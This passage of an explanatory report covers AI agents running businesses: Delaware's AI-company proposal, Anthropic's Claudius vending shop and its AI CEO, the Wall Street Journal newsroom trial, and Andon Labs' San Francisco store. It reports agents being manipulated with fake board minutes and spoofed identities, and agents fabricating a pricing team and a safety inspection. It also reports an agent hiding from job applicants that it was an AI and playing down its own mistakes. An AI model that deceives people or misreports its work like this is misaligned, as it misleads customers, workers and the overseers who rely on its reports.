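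The draft also presumes that a software agent knows any fact it can derive from its training, and that it intended the consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. This would make it harder for an AIC to defend a false statement to a supplier by arguing that no human meant to deceive.

The member would generally not be liable for the AIC's debts if the company had enough capital. But the member would have to keep adding money to maintain that capital, and creditors could enforce this duty. This is stricter than for an ordinary LLC, whose owners normally risk only what they have put in or promised. The member would also be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud, or for letting it operate outside its stated purpose when the member knew or should have known it was doing so. An instruction to make money in any way possible would be hard to reconcile with the draft, which requires a reasonably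 detailed statement of purpose and defines an AI agent as software with "specific, predetermined goals".

Each trial could last up to 24 months, and applicants would have to swear that they can shut the agent down. The Delaware secretary of state could suspend a trial immediately. AICs would have to tell business partners about the trial before dealing with them, but most records given to the state would stay secret.

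Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) defended the plan in a *Fortune* op-ed, arguing that a ban would fail and that a legal form would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". An ordinary company using an AI agent already provides such a target, so the AIC's capital rule and its presumptions about knowledge and intent are stronger reasons to support it. Both writers have an interest in the plan. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the state's partner on the proposal, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the secretary of state who would administer it.

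On 26 October 2026, James Comer, chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the AIC, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). By 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature, according to Quinn.

### Bills to keep AI out of management

Bills in Ohio and Missouri would bar AI from running companies. Ohio's *House Bill 469* would prevent AI from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company and void any such appointment. The legislature's website lists the bill as still in a House committee. The Missouri House's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, a bill from the 2026 session, contains a similar ban.

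Both bills would also deny AI legal personhood. That alone would not stop Bayern's scheme, in which the LLC is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions, but the phrase "similar role" might. Neither ban would clearly affect a business like Andon Market, where the agent can do the same work without holding any legal office.

A company run by software may be hard to punish even if it is subject to the law. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that such companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves. If a court dissolved one company, a copy of its software might carry on the same business through another company. Delaware's draft would require applicants to be able to shut down their agent, but it does not explicitly ban copying the agent.

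## What happened when Claude ran an office shop?

In spring 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Unlike VITAL and Tang Yu, the model had money to work with and instructions to make more. TIME, which saw the results before Anthropic published them that June, reported that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. Daniel Freeman of Anthropic told the magazine that the researchers were thinking ahead to models that might control millions or billions of dollars.

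### Who did what

The shop was a small fridge with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for paying. Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending business and wanted to try a real one. Its founders explained on *Reality*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, that they pitched the idea to Anthropic, an existing customer, because they thought vandals would wreck a machine in a public place.

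In an article carried by To Vima, Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, described a vending machine as the simplest real-world version of a business. Axel Backlund, co-founder of Andon Labs, said in *Autonomous Organizations*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that even a badly run machine gets passers-by, while a new online shop may get no visitors at all. He also thought the job was easy enough for any adult, and that a simple program could do it adequately by reordering whatever sold well.

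Anthropic named the shopkeeper Claudius to distinguish it from other uses of Claude. Its instructions were to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers. The one hard limit was bankruptcy if the balance fell below $0, and the shop never came near it. The part of the instructions that Anthropic published has no profit target or rule about discounts, but it does include some practical limits, such as room for about ten products in each slot of the machine.

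Claudius had tools for searching the web, keeping notes, sending emails and changing the prices on the iPad. It talked to customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, on the workplace chat program Slack. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop a product, and how to answer requests. Anthropic told it that it could sell things other than the usual snacks and drinks.

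People at Andon Labs did the physical work, such as restocking the fridge, and answered Claudius's questions. The email tool couldn't send real emails, so Claudius's messages to suppliers went to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler without Claudius knowing. Claudius also couldn't make payments. Anthropic explained in its December 2025 report on the project that this restriction forced Claudius to check with a person before buying anything.

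So Andon Labs could presumably have stopped any order, though Anthropic describes no case in which it did. That makes the losses a reasonable measure of Claudius's own judgment. But Claudius never had to deal with a real wholesaler, who might have delivered late or refused such small orders.

### Good service, bad business

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also acted on customers' ideas. After one employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service to do that.

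From the start, employees tried to make Claude misbehave. It turned down their orders for sensitive items and their requests for instructions on making harmful substances, and Freeman told TIME that it refused to sell them methamphetamine. AI companies train their chatbots to refuse such requests, so this behavior probably carried over from Claude's ordinary use.

Claudius's business sense was much worse. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the United States. The sale would have earned the shop $85 before any delivery charge or fee for Andon Labs' labour, about two-fifths of the month's loss. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions.

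Claudius rarely adjusted its prices to earn more. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it took Sumo Citrus, a large mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. At an extra 45 cents each, the shop would have had to sell about 190 of them to match what it gave up on the Irn-Bru. Claudius also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

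Claudius lost the most money on metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal about as dense as gold, and colleagues joined in. Claudius ordered about 40 cubes, according to TIME, and sold most of them at a loss. It had quoted prices without first researching what the cubes cost.

Janelle Shane's blog AI Weirdness gives approximate figures from Anthropic's graph of the shop's net worth. The shop's net worth fell steadily from $1,000 to $850, recovered slowly to $900, and then dropped sharply to $750 around the time of the cube order. If the cubes account for the whole drop, they cost the shop about $150, or a little under $4 each. Without them, the shop would still have lost about $100 over the month.

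Discounts probably explain much of the rest. Employees talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes, and it let many other customers use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. Kevin Troy of Anthropic told TIME that appeals to fairness often worked, such as complaining that a colleague had got a code. Claudius also gave some things away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

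Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, which lowered the price for nearly every customer. If a $3 can costs the shop $2, the discount cuts the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When an employee pointed out that Anthropic staff made up "99% of your customers", Claudius agreed that this was "an excellent point" and, after more discussion, announced a plan to get rid of discount codes. Within days it was offering them again.

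For a time, Claudius told customers to send their money to an account it had made up on the payment app Venmo, so the shop risked not being paid.

### The blazer and the red tie

A strange episode began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs. AI researchers call such an invention a hallucination. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed out the mistake, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

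The exchange continued overnight. Claudius claimed that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. It then began to write as though it were human.

On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It apologised to one employee who was having trouble finding it and promised to stay by the machine until 10:30. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

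April Fool's Day gave Claudius a way to explain its claim to be human. Its notes recorded a meeting at which Anthropic security supposedly said that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke was real. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's episode, which another Claude model wrote, gives the length of the delusion as 36 hours. That is almost certainly too long, because Claudius didn't start claiming to be human until the night of 31 March, and even from noon that day to the end of 1 April is only about 36 hours.

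Anthropic could not explain what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It acknowledged that the set-up was somewhat deceptive and that Claudius had discovered some of the deception. For example, Anthropic had told Claudius it was using email when it was actually using Slack. The deception may have made a false story more likely, but it was part of the set-up, and Anthropic reports only one such episode.

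Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to imitate all kinds of characters from its training text, and that further training refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Many of the characters in the text are human, so the model sometimes writes the assistant's lines as if the assistant were human too. The blazer and tie are one of their examples. If they are right, a model that had already written about a colleague called Sarah and a contract signing could easily have gone on to describe Claudius as a man in a tie. But the theory doesn't explain why Claudius invented Sarah that afternoon.

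For a business, Claudius's invented conversation with Sarah was a bigger problem than its claim about wearing a tie, because the conversation led Claudius to threaten the people who restocked its fridge. Anthropic was also concerned that if many businesses ran on similar models, they might all go wrong for the same reason.

### Was Claudius too helpful to make money?

Anthropic's main explanation for the discounts was Claude's training. Developers reward a chatbot for being helpful, so it learns to give people what they ask for, and a shopkeeper who does that will sell too cheaply. Anthropic offered this as speculation in June 2025. By December it had tried newer models in the shop. It compared their decisions to those of "a friend who just wants to be nice" and suspected that the same training caused many of their problems too.

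Evidence from other machines supports this. Andon Labs tried six models in its seven office vending machines and found that all the agents flattered customers and gave in to them too easily. Reminding an agent of its profit goal helped balance customers' constant requests, so the agents could apparently make better decisions when someone argued for the business as well as the customers.

But helpfulness can't explain why Claude didn't order the Irn-Bru. The customer wanted the drinks and the shop would have made $85, so an agent that cared only about pleasing people should have placed the order as quickly as one that cared only about money. The invented Venmo account didn't help anyone either.

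Anthropic's other explanations, weak tools and poor memory, fit these cases somewhat better. Claudius had no proper system for tracking customers and their requests, so it could lose a request once the conversation moved on. That might also be why the discounts came back. But a better memory wouldn't have made Claudius follow its polite reply about Irn-Bru with an order. A chatbot has usually finished its work once it has sent a good answer, and Claudius seems to have treated its reply to the customer's offer the same way.

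Anthropic proposed a fix for each weakness. Firmer instructions and regular reviews of the business might reduce the discounts, while better search and customer-tracking software would help with suppliers and memory. In the longer term, developers could train a model for business through reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions and discourages bad ones, such as selling heavy metals at a loss.

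### Were AI middle managers on the way?

Despite the loss, Anthropic concluded that "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon". It thought better tools could fix many of Claudius's failures and that rapidly improving models would help with others. An AI manager would also only have to be about as good as a person and cheaper in some cases.

Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it sells Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently warned that AI could eliminate nearly half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and a competent AI shopkeeper would have made that warning more believable. But Anthropic also saw dangers if AI agents succeeded in business, because criminals could use an agent that reliably earns money to finance their activities, and a more advanced AI might have its own reasons to gather resources without human oversight.

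Al-Sibai, in *Anthropic Let an AI Agent Run a Small Shop*, rejected even Anthropic's milder claim that Claudius had come close to success, and thought the trial showed how bad AI is at managing things in the real world. Al-Sibai was right about the finances, since a person who reordered popular snacks at a fixed markup would probably have made more money than Claudius with little effort. Claudius came close in only some parts of the job, such as finding suppliers.

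Shane makes a more fundamental objection in AI Weirdness, arguing that language models are "basically doing improv" and follow their instructions only while that is the most likely way to continue the script. A clever customer can get them to stop by changing the scenario, and Shane doesn't expect this problem to go away. Claude's return to offering discounts and its claim to be human both fit this description well.

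The experiment is less convincing as evidence that AI can't manage a shop, because an owner can add safeguards against a gullible agent. Payment software that blocked sales below cost would have prevented the losses on the cubes, whatever customers talked Claudius into. Later versions of the shop did much better with new models and tools, although employees could still trick the AI.

When the programmer Simon Willison first read about the set-up, he wondered whether Anthropic could trust its staff not to trick the AI. The staff evidently did trick it. Claudius's customers knew that an AI ran the fridge, could haggle with it on Slack, and found it funny to order tungsten from it.

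Such customers made the trial harder than running an ordinary shop, but it was easier in other ways. The shop had steady customers in the same building, and Andon Labs' staff were there to correct mistakes. The reported loss also doesn't seem to include the cost of running the model.

It was also a single run, in which one office joke may have caused more than half the loss. Without the joke, or with a few sales like the Irn-Bru, the same model might have broken even. But other models and machines also had weak results. By late August 2025, Andon Labs' seven machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 users, and none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. Those machines also had playful customers, so jokes may have hurt their results too.

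The trial was a poor test of middle management, because middle managers take direction from above and supervise people below them. Claudius had no boss, and the closest it came to supervising people was asking Andon Labs to restock the fridge. It might well have done better with a narrower job and a person who had to approve its discounts. Anthropic also didn't have a person run the same fridge for a month, so it couldn't tell how far Claudius was from being "competitive with human performance at a lower cost".

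Andon Labs went on to advertise its vending machine as "the first business run by an AI agent", according to Retail Systems. Within a year of the first results, the project had grown into AI-run shops and cafés, Lichtenberg reported.

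## What changed when the shop got new models, tools and an AI boss?

Anthropic tried most of its proposed fixes during the rest of 2025, and the office shop began to make money. By December, when Anthropic published a second report on Project Vend, weeks with a loss had become rare. Claudius had moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Its business, which it named "Vendings and Stuff", had two machines in San Francisco and had opened in New York and London. Anthropic's chart of weekly results shows heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

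Anthropic rewrote the instructions, gave Claudius better tools and added two more AI agents, a merchandise designer and a chief executive. It didn't train a model for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation.

### Better tools and a checklist

Several of the tools gave Claudius facts it had forgotten or never looked up. Customer relationship management software, which tracks customers, suppliers and orders, let it retrieve a request after the conversation had dropped out of its context window. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. An agent that can see it paid $60 for a tungsten cube, for example, is much less likely to sell the cube for $45.

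Claudius also got a web browser for checking prices and delivery times on suppliers' websites, and a tool for creating payment links, which let it collect the money for a special order before buying the item. This protects a small shop from customers who ask for something unusual and never pay, but it doesn't help if the price is too low.

Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a procedure for new requests. Earlier, Claudius had tended to reply at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Under the new procedure, it had to check both with its research tools first. Customers got higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic.

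The procedure probably worked because a language model bases its answer on the text in front of it. If that text contains only a customer pleading for a cheap cube, the model has little reason to quote a high price. Looking up the supplier's price adds the cost to the text. Anthropic compared the procedure to office bureaucracy, which helps a company remember past mistakes. The comparison suits an AI agent especially well, because an agent can completely forget last week's mistake. But the check was only an instruction that the payment software didn't enforce, so a persuasive customer might still have talked Claudius out of it.

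### A separate agent for merchandise

The merchandise agent, Clothius, made custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. It could place a customer's image on a product and order it. Its most popular custom product was an Anthropic stress ball, which had a profit margin of more than 40%, according to The Decoder's reading of the charts. Hats with the "Vendings and Stuff" name sold at a loss of about 50%, and Anthropic isn't sure why they were so cheap.

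Clothius even made a profit on some kinds of tungsten cube. This became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and began engraving the cubes itself. If the reported profit leaves out the cost of that machine, it overstates how profitable the cubes were.

Anthropic attributes part of Clothius's success to the clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius's products must also have helped, because nobody else in the office was selling custom stress balls, whereas Claudius had once tried to sell Coke Zero next to a fridge where it was free.

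### Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive

Anthropic added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, hoping it would push Claudius to earn more and give away less. Both agents ran on the same underlying model. Seymour could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents.

After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Seymour refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

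Meanwhile, the shop gave three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits. These can cost more than the discounts they replace. Suppose an item costs the shop $6 and sells for $10. A 20% discount cuts the profit from $4 to $2. If the shop instead refunds the full $10 and the customer keeps the item, the shop loses $6. Anthropic didn't report how many refunds and credits the shop gave or what they were worth, so it is hard to tell whether Seymour saved money overall. Anthropic suspected that the shop became profitable despite its chief executive.

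One of Seymour's messages praised Claudius for a day with $408.75 in revenue and set a "Q3 Mission" of $15,000. Revenue so far was $2,649.20, and Seymour said $12,287.25 remained, but the correct figure was $12,350.80. Seymour may have mixed figures from different times, since its answer would be right if revenue had been $2,712.75. The $63.55 error did no harm, but a supervisor that makes subtraction errors can't be relied on to check a shopkeeper's accounts.

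The target was a bigger problem. By late August, Andon Labs' seven office machines had sold only about $14,000 of goods since the first one opened, so $15,000 in one quarter was very ambitious. The target was also for revenue, which Claudius could have raised by selling more tungsten at a loss. Seymour's message forbade margins below 50%, but even the popular stress ball may have sold at a lower margin.

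Seymour's targets also left the difficult part to Claudius, because they mostly specified results. An order never to sell at a loss is useful only if the agent knows the cost when it quotes a price, and the checklist made Claudius find that out.

Seymour might have made up for this by catching Claudius's mistakes, but a supervisor does that well only if it makes different mistakes. If a shopkeeper makes a bad decision one time in ten, and a supervisor independently misses one bad decision in ten, only 1% of decisions are bad and get through. If both fall for the same arguments, the figure stays close to 10%. Seymour and Claudius had the same training, including training to be helpful, and the same gaps in their knowledge. Seymour also presumably heard about many customers from Claudius, which had often already taken the customer's side. A different model as boss might have helped a little,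 but all six models in Andon Labs' machines were too eager to please.

Seymour and Claudius also encouraged each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". After nearly 13 hours, Seymour celebrated the shop's growth from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", although the shop had machines on two continents at most.

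Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes similar behaviour, with agents' language becoming more dramatic as they talk to themselves and each other. They probably copy the tone of earlier messages. In one case, customers wanted refunds, and the Andon Labs staff who handled them by hand hadn't replied for about half an hour. The CEO agent wrote at length about an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE" and created many pointless notes and tasks. Andon Labs warned that in extreme cases agents feel such urgency that they stop using their tools efficiently. Anthropic eventually stopped Seymour's nightly rambling with firmer instructions.

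Seymour, the AI CEO, had enough authority. Andon Labs ran one set-up, probably Anthropic's, with two shop agents and a CEO for months and didn't see a shop agent overrule or sidestep the CEO. Claudius accepted Seymour's decisions, but they weren't much better than the ones Claudius made itself.

### The onion contract

An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius whether it would make a contract for a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Neither Claudius nor Seymour saw a problem. Seymour proposed 400 pounds for $260, or $0.65 a pound, the midpoint of one supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80.

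Under Seymour's terms, the engineer would buy the onions directly in January. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the onions cost more than $0.65 a pound, and the engineer would pay the shop if they cost less.

| January price per pound | Payment |
|---|---|
| $0.50 | Engineer pays the shop $60 |
| $0.65 | None |
| $0.80 | Shop pays the engineer $60 |
| $1.30 | Shop pays the engineer $260 |

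So the shop would not have sold any onions. It would have taken on a bet, apparently without charging a fee, with a maximum gain of $260 (if onions became free) and no limit on its losses. Seymour called the idea "Brilliant!" and thought it could work for other bulk goods.

Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, and Seymour cancelled the plan. Anthropic wrote that the act bans contracts of this kind, but it may not have covered this one. The current text, in U.S. Code's *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts* (2024), bans contracts for future delivery of onions made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade". U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture* defines a board of trade as an organised exchange or other trading facility, and an office Slack channel is probably neither.

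The deal was probably illegal for another reason. Because the two sides would have exchanged only the difference in price, it looks like a swap, a contract that pays out according to the price of something without requiring either side to deliver it. Federal commodity trading law, as published by FindLaw, allows only an "eligible contract participant" to enter into a swap outside a designated exchange. An individual generally needs more than $10 million invested to qualify.

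The onion ban is popular trivia, so it was very likely in the model's training data, but the model apparently didn't make the connection when a customer made a friendly request. A checklist that required the agents to research the law before agreeing to a new kind of contract might have helped here too.

### A security guard and an election

Claudius also handled shoplifting badly. When an employee reported that people were taking things from the fridge without paying, it wanted to message the thieves and demand payment, though it had no way of knowing who they were. It then tried to recruit the employee as its security officer for $10 an hour.

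California's minimum wage in 2025 was $16.50, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California's minimum wage set to increase to $16.90 per hour* (2025). San Francisco's rose to $19.18 that July, according to the San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement (2025). A colleague pointed out that the offer was too low and that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius replied that the plan would have needed the CEO's approval anyway, but this was not very reassuring because Seymour, the CEO, often said yes.

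Seymour almost didn't get the job. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Someone else told Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for that name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the claim and announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to step in and give the job to Seymour. An ordinary online poll with one vote per person would have avoided the dispute.

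### The newsroom trial

Anthropic's employees had been trying to trick Claudius for months and were losing interest, so the company looked for new testers. In mid-November 2025 it gave a machine to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, recounted in the newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) that the business was bankrupt after three weeks.

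The machine was a cabinet with a large fridge and a touch screen. It had no sensors or door locks, so it relied on customers' honesty and a security camera that Stern had fixed to the top. Stern stocked the shelves and recorded the inventory. Claudius started with $1,000, chose the products, set the prices and haggled with journalists on Slack.

For the first week Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7, the model from phase one, and a person had to approve its purchases. The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, had Seymour Cash as its boss and could place individual orders of up to $80 without approval.

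When only a few people were using the Slack channel, Claudius refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and turned down requests for cigarettes. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours sending Claudius more than 140 messages and persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It responded by announcing an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", during which everything would be free for two hours.

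Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, made the giveaway last longer. He told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which didn't exist, and had to stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. It also told one journalist that it had left cash for her beside the machine.

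By then Claudius had lost more than $1,000. The article's headline puts the loss at "hundreds of dollars", perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

Requiring human approval didn't prevent these losses. An approval step protects a business only if the person approving cares about its money, and the newsroom was enjoying the chaos. If the rule was still in force when Claudius ordered the PlayStation, someone in the newsroom must have approved it.

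The second version began better. Seymour ended the free offer, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and unusual requests. Long then returned with a document that she used to claim the shop was a public-benefit corporation, a company with both social and commercial purposes, which supposedly included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She also supplied minutes of an invented board meeting at which the directors had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority and all profit-making activity.

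Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared fabricated. Seymour ordered it to accept nothing unless a real board member confirmed the meeting. But after talking further with Claudius, Seymour accepted the coup, and everything was free again.

In the onion case the agents hadn't noticed a problem, but here they recognised the trick and had a sensible plan, which they didn't stick to. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window had filled up, making it easier to lose track of goals and rules. Logan Graham of Anthropic told the newspaper that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions ordinary Claude users get. A minimum price built into the till would have stayed in force after the coup, whatever the agents believed about the board.

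Graham saw the trial as progress and said that earlier models would have done far worse. The trial only weakly supports this, since both versions ended up giving everything away. The second version had a better model, but it could also spend money without approval and faced reporters who had a week's practice, so an improvement in the model could have been hard to see.

### Andon Labs' seven machines

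Andon Labs' seven office machines, presumably including Anthropic's, also had poor results in August 2025. Based on Andon Labs' figures, their total sales averaged about $2,000 per machine and less than $30 per user.

Some of the mistakes involved large losses on paper. During a "happy hour", an agent running on Sonnet 4 sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 in return for $40 in revenue. In another case, an agent created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

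Pranksters also exploited a weakness in the scaffolding, which showed the agents only people's names on Slack. Some copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs lost nothing because a person still had to confirm the final purchase. This approval step seems to have worked better than the newsroom's because the company running the machines controlled it and didn't want to buy laptops to resell for $5.

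The agents also lied to satisfy people. One running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, said that a pricing team reviewed its prices. When asked who was on the team, it invented four names. When Petersson asked for the latest monthly safety inspection, which didn't exist, an agent on the same model produced a link and a summary reporting no fire hazards, even though it had written in its reasoning that it didn't have the file.

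Andon Labs used other AI models to look for such behaviour because the agents produced too much text for its staff to read. These monitors received only short stretches of conversation and often couldn't tell whether an agent's statement was true, so the company also occasionally gave longer records to a reasoning model.

### Why did Anthropic's shop become profitable?

Better models probably explain some of the improvement. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, and the unbroken run of profitable weeks began in October. But Sonnet 4, which ran the shop earlier in phase two, offered the Cybertruck for $1, so the upgrade to Sonnet 4 can't have been enough by itself.

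Anthropic changed Claudius's tools and instructions along with the models, kept adjusting the set-up throughout, and didn't test the changes one at a time. It could have found out how much the newer models contributed by giving Sonnet 3.7 the new tools and checklist and running it alongside Sonnet 4.5 with similar customers.

Expansion may also have made the results look steadier. The chart combines all the locations, so a good week in San Francisco could hide a bad one in London. Clothius's merchandise also gave the business new products with better margins.

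The customers' behaviour may have mattered just as much. Claudius gave discounts when people pressed it, and Anthropic said its employees had begun to tire of doing so. That would have raised profits even if Claudius had become no better at refusing. In November, while the office shop was making money every week, a similar system with the same model and the same AI boss was giving away its stock at the *Wall Street Journal*. The newsroom's machine was new and ran only briefly, but the most obvious difference was its customers.

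At a *Fortune* conference in June 2026, Petersson said that Anthropic's machine was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", Lichtenberg reported. He added that, a year after the launch, he didn't think humans could do much better. He may be right about ordinary stocking and selling, but in December 2025 Anthropic wrote that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support" to deliver goods and to get out of trouble with customers. Unless the shop paid for all that help, its profits overstate how well it would have done alone.

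## Can an AI open a shop or café and manage staff?

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave two agents a harder job than running the office vending machines, which had regular customers in the same building and no employees. Each agent had commercial premises and a budget. Luna opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and Mona opened Andon Café in Stockholm. Both agents hired people and got their businesses running, but neither business has made a profit.

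| | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model | Luna, on Anthropic's Claude | Mona, at first on Google's Gemini |
| Starting budget | $100,000 | About $21,000 |
| First weeks | $13,000 lost by late April | $5,700 in sales, less than $5,000 of the budget left |
| Latest figures | $60,000 of the budget left in mid-September | Fewer than ten purchases on most days in mid-November |

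### Opening the shop

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco, at a reported $7,500 a month. It told Luna to open a store there and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural, according to Stan. The books it stocked included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns that advanced AI could escape human control.

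Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. It found Felix Johnson, the store lead, on the job site Indeed, according to ABC7 News' *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*.

Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna didn't tell applicants it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring someone. Most people would want to know that their manager is a program before accepting a job. Luna had a reason to hide it, because a shop without staff can't make a profit. Andon Labs could have prevented this by adding a fixed disclosure to every job advertisement.

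The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents drawn from press reports, adds that Luna made false statements about its own actions. Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error.

By late April the shop had three workers. Luna paid Johnson $24 an hour and the other two, both women, $22, with no benefits, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). When the newspaper asked about this by email, Luna said Johnson had more experience but didn't explain the lack of benefits. Both rates were above the city's minimum wage of $19.18. Three workers are too few to show whether Luna favours men, and its explanation may well be true.

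### Candles, seat covers and missing price tags

Luna was worse at running the shop than at opening it. It kept ordering candles, according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). It also bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the shop's bathroom, mistook them for stock and listed them for sale.

A scheduling mistake left the shop without staff for three days, so it had to close. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs told ABC7 News that Luna then wrote several messages playing down the problem. A wrong order for candles wastes some money, but playing down mistakes makes them harder for the owner to notice.

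Luna was much better than Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, at resisting customers' attempts to get a bargain. A visitor named Lee tried to negotiate over a $75 hoodie and learn how Luna set its prices. Luna didn't give in or reveal its margins, and Lee told Axios that it held up better than he had expected. Luna ran on a newer model than Claudius, which may explain the difference. But Lee was only one visitor on one day, whereas nearly 70 journalists had spent weeks trying to manipulate the *Wall Street Journal*'s machine.

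Some of the shop's problems came from Andon Labs. The founders left off price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna, according to Shop Association. To learn a price, a customer picked up a telephone receiver and told Luna what they wanted to buy. A mug cost $28, a handful of pistachios $14 and a bar of soap $10.

When an SFGate reporter tried to buy a can of Olipop, a soft drink, the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it to him. Luna said over the phone that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The reporter did get his drink, but Slashdot quotes him as saying it would have been easier to buy it from a person. A shop that makes customers phone the manager to buy a drink will lose some sales, even if the manager is good.

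Luna predicted in April that it would make a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought this unlikely, and Luna did not make a profit in that time.

### Does the rent count?

At $7,500 a month, the rent alone would use up Luna's $100,000 in a little over 13 months. Over the three-year lease, it comes to $270,000. So it matters a good deal whether the shop's published results include the rent.

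They probably don't. Axios reported that money from Anthropic and Andon Labs would cover rent and operations for three years. (Axios calls Andon Labs an arm of Anthropic, but it is a separate company.)

The figures from September also suggest that the balance leaves out some costs. Screens in the shop showed that Luna had $60,000 left after about five months, so it had used $40,000. Rent for five months is $37,500, and two full-time workers at $24 and $22 an hour would have cost about $40,000, which makes almost $78,000 before buying any stock. Sales can't have made up the difference, because SFGate reported that revenue was far below the cost of the AI's tokens. The balance must therefore exclude the rent, the wages or the token bill, and perhaps more than one of them.

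If SFGate's revenue figure was right and the shop had two full-time workers throughout, it lost at least $78,000 in those five months, about twice the loss the screens showed.

Any manager would have found it hard to break even there. Rent and two full-time wages come to about $15,500 a month. If the shop keeps half the price of each item after paying the supplier, it needs $31,000 of sales a month to cover rent and wages. That is around $1,000 a day, or about 36 of the $28 mugs. When a clerk spoke to *IEEE Spectrum*, two customers had come in during the first hour of his shift. Both took free pins and stickers but bought nothing.

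A new shop run by a person might also have lost money in its first five months. Andon Labs has no similar shop with a human manager for comparison, so the loss doesn't show how much worse Luna is than a person. But it does show that Luna hadn't found products that enough people wanted, which was an important part of the job.

If the balance kept falling at the same rate after September, it would reach zero in spring 2027, about two years before the lease ends. By early December, no one seems to have announced that the shop had closed.

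### Mona's café in Stockholm

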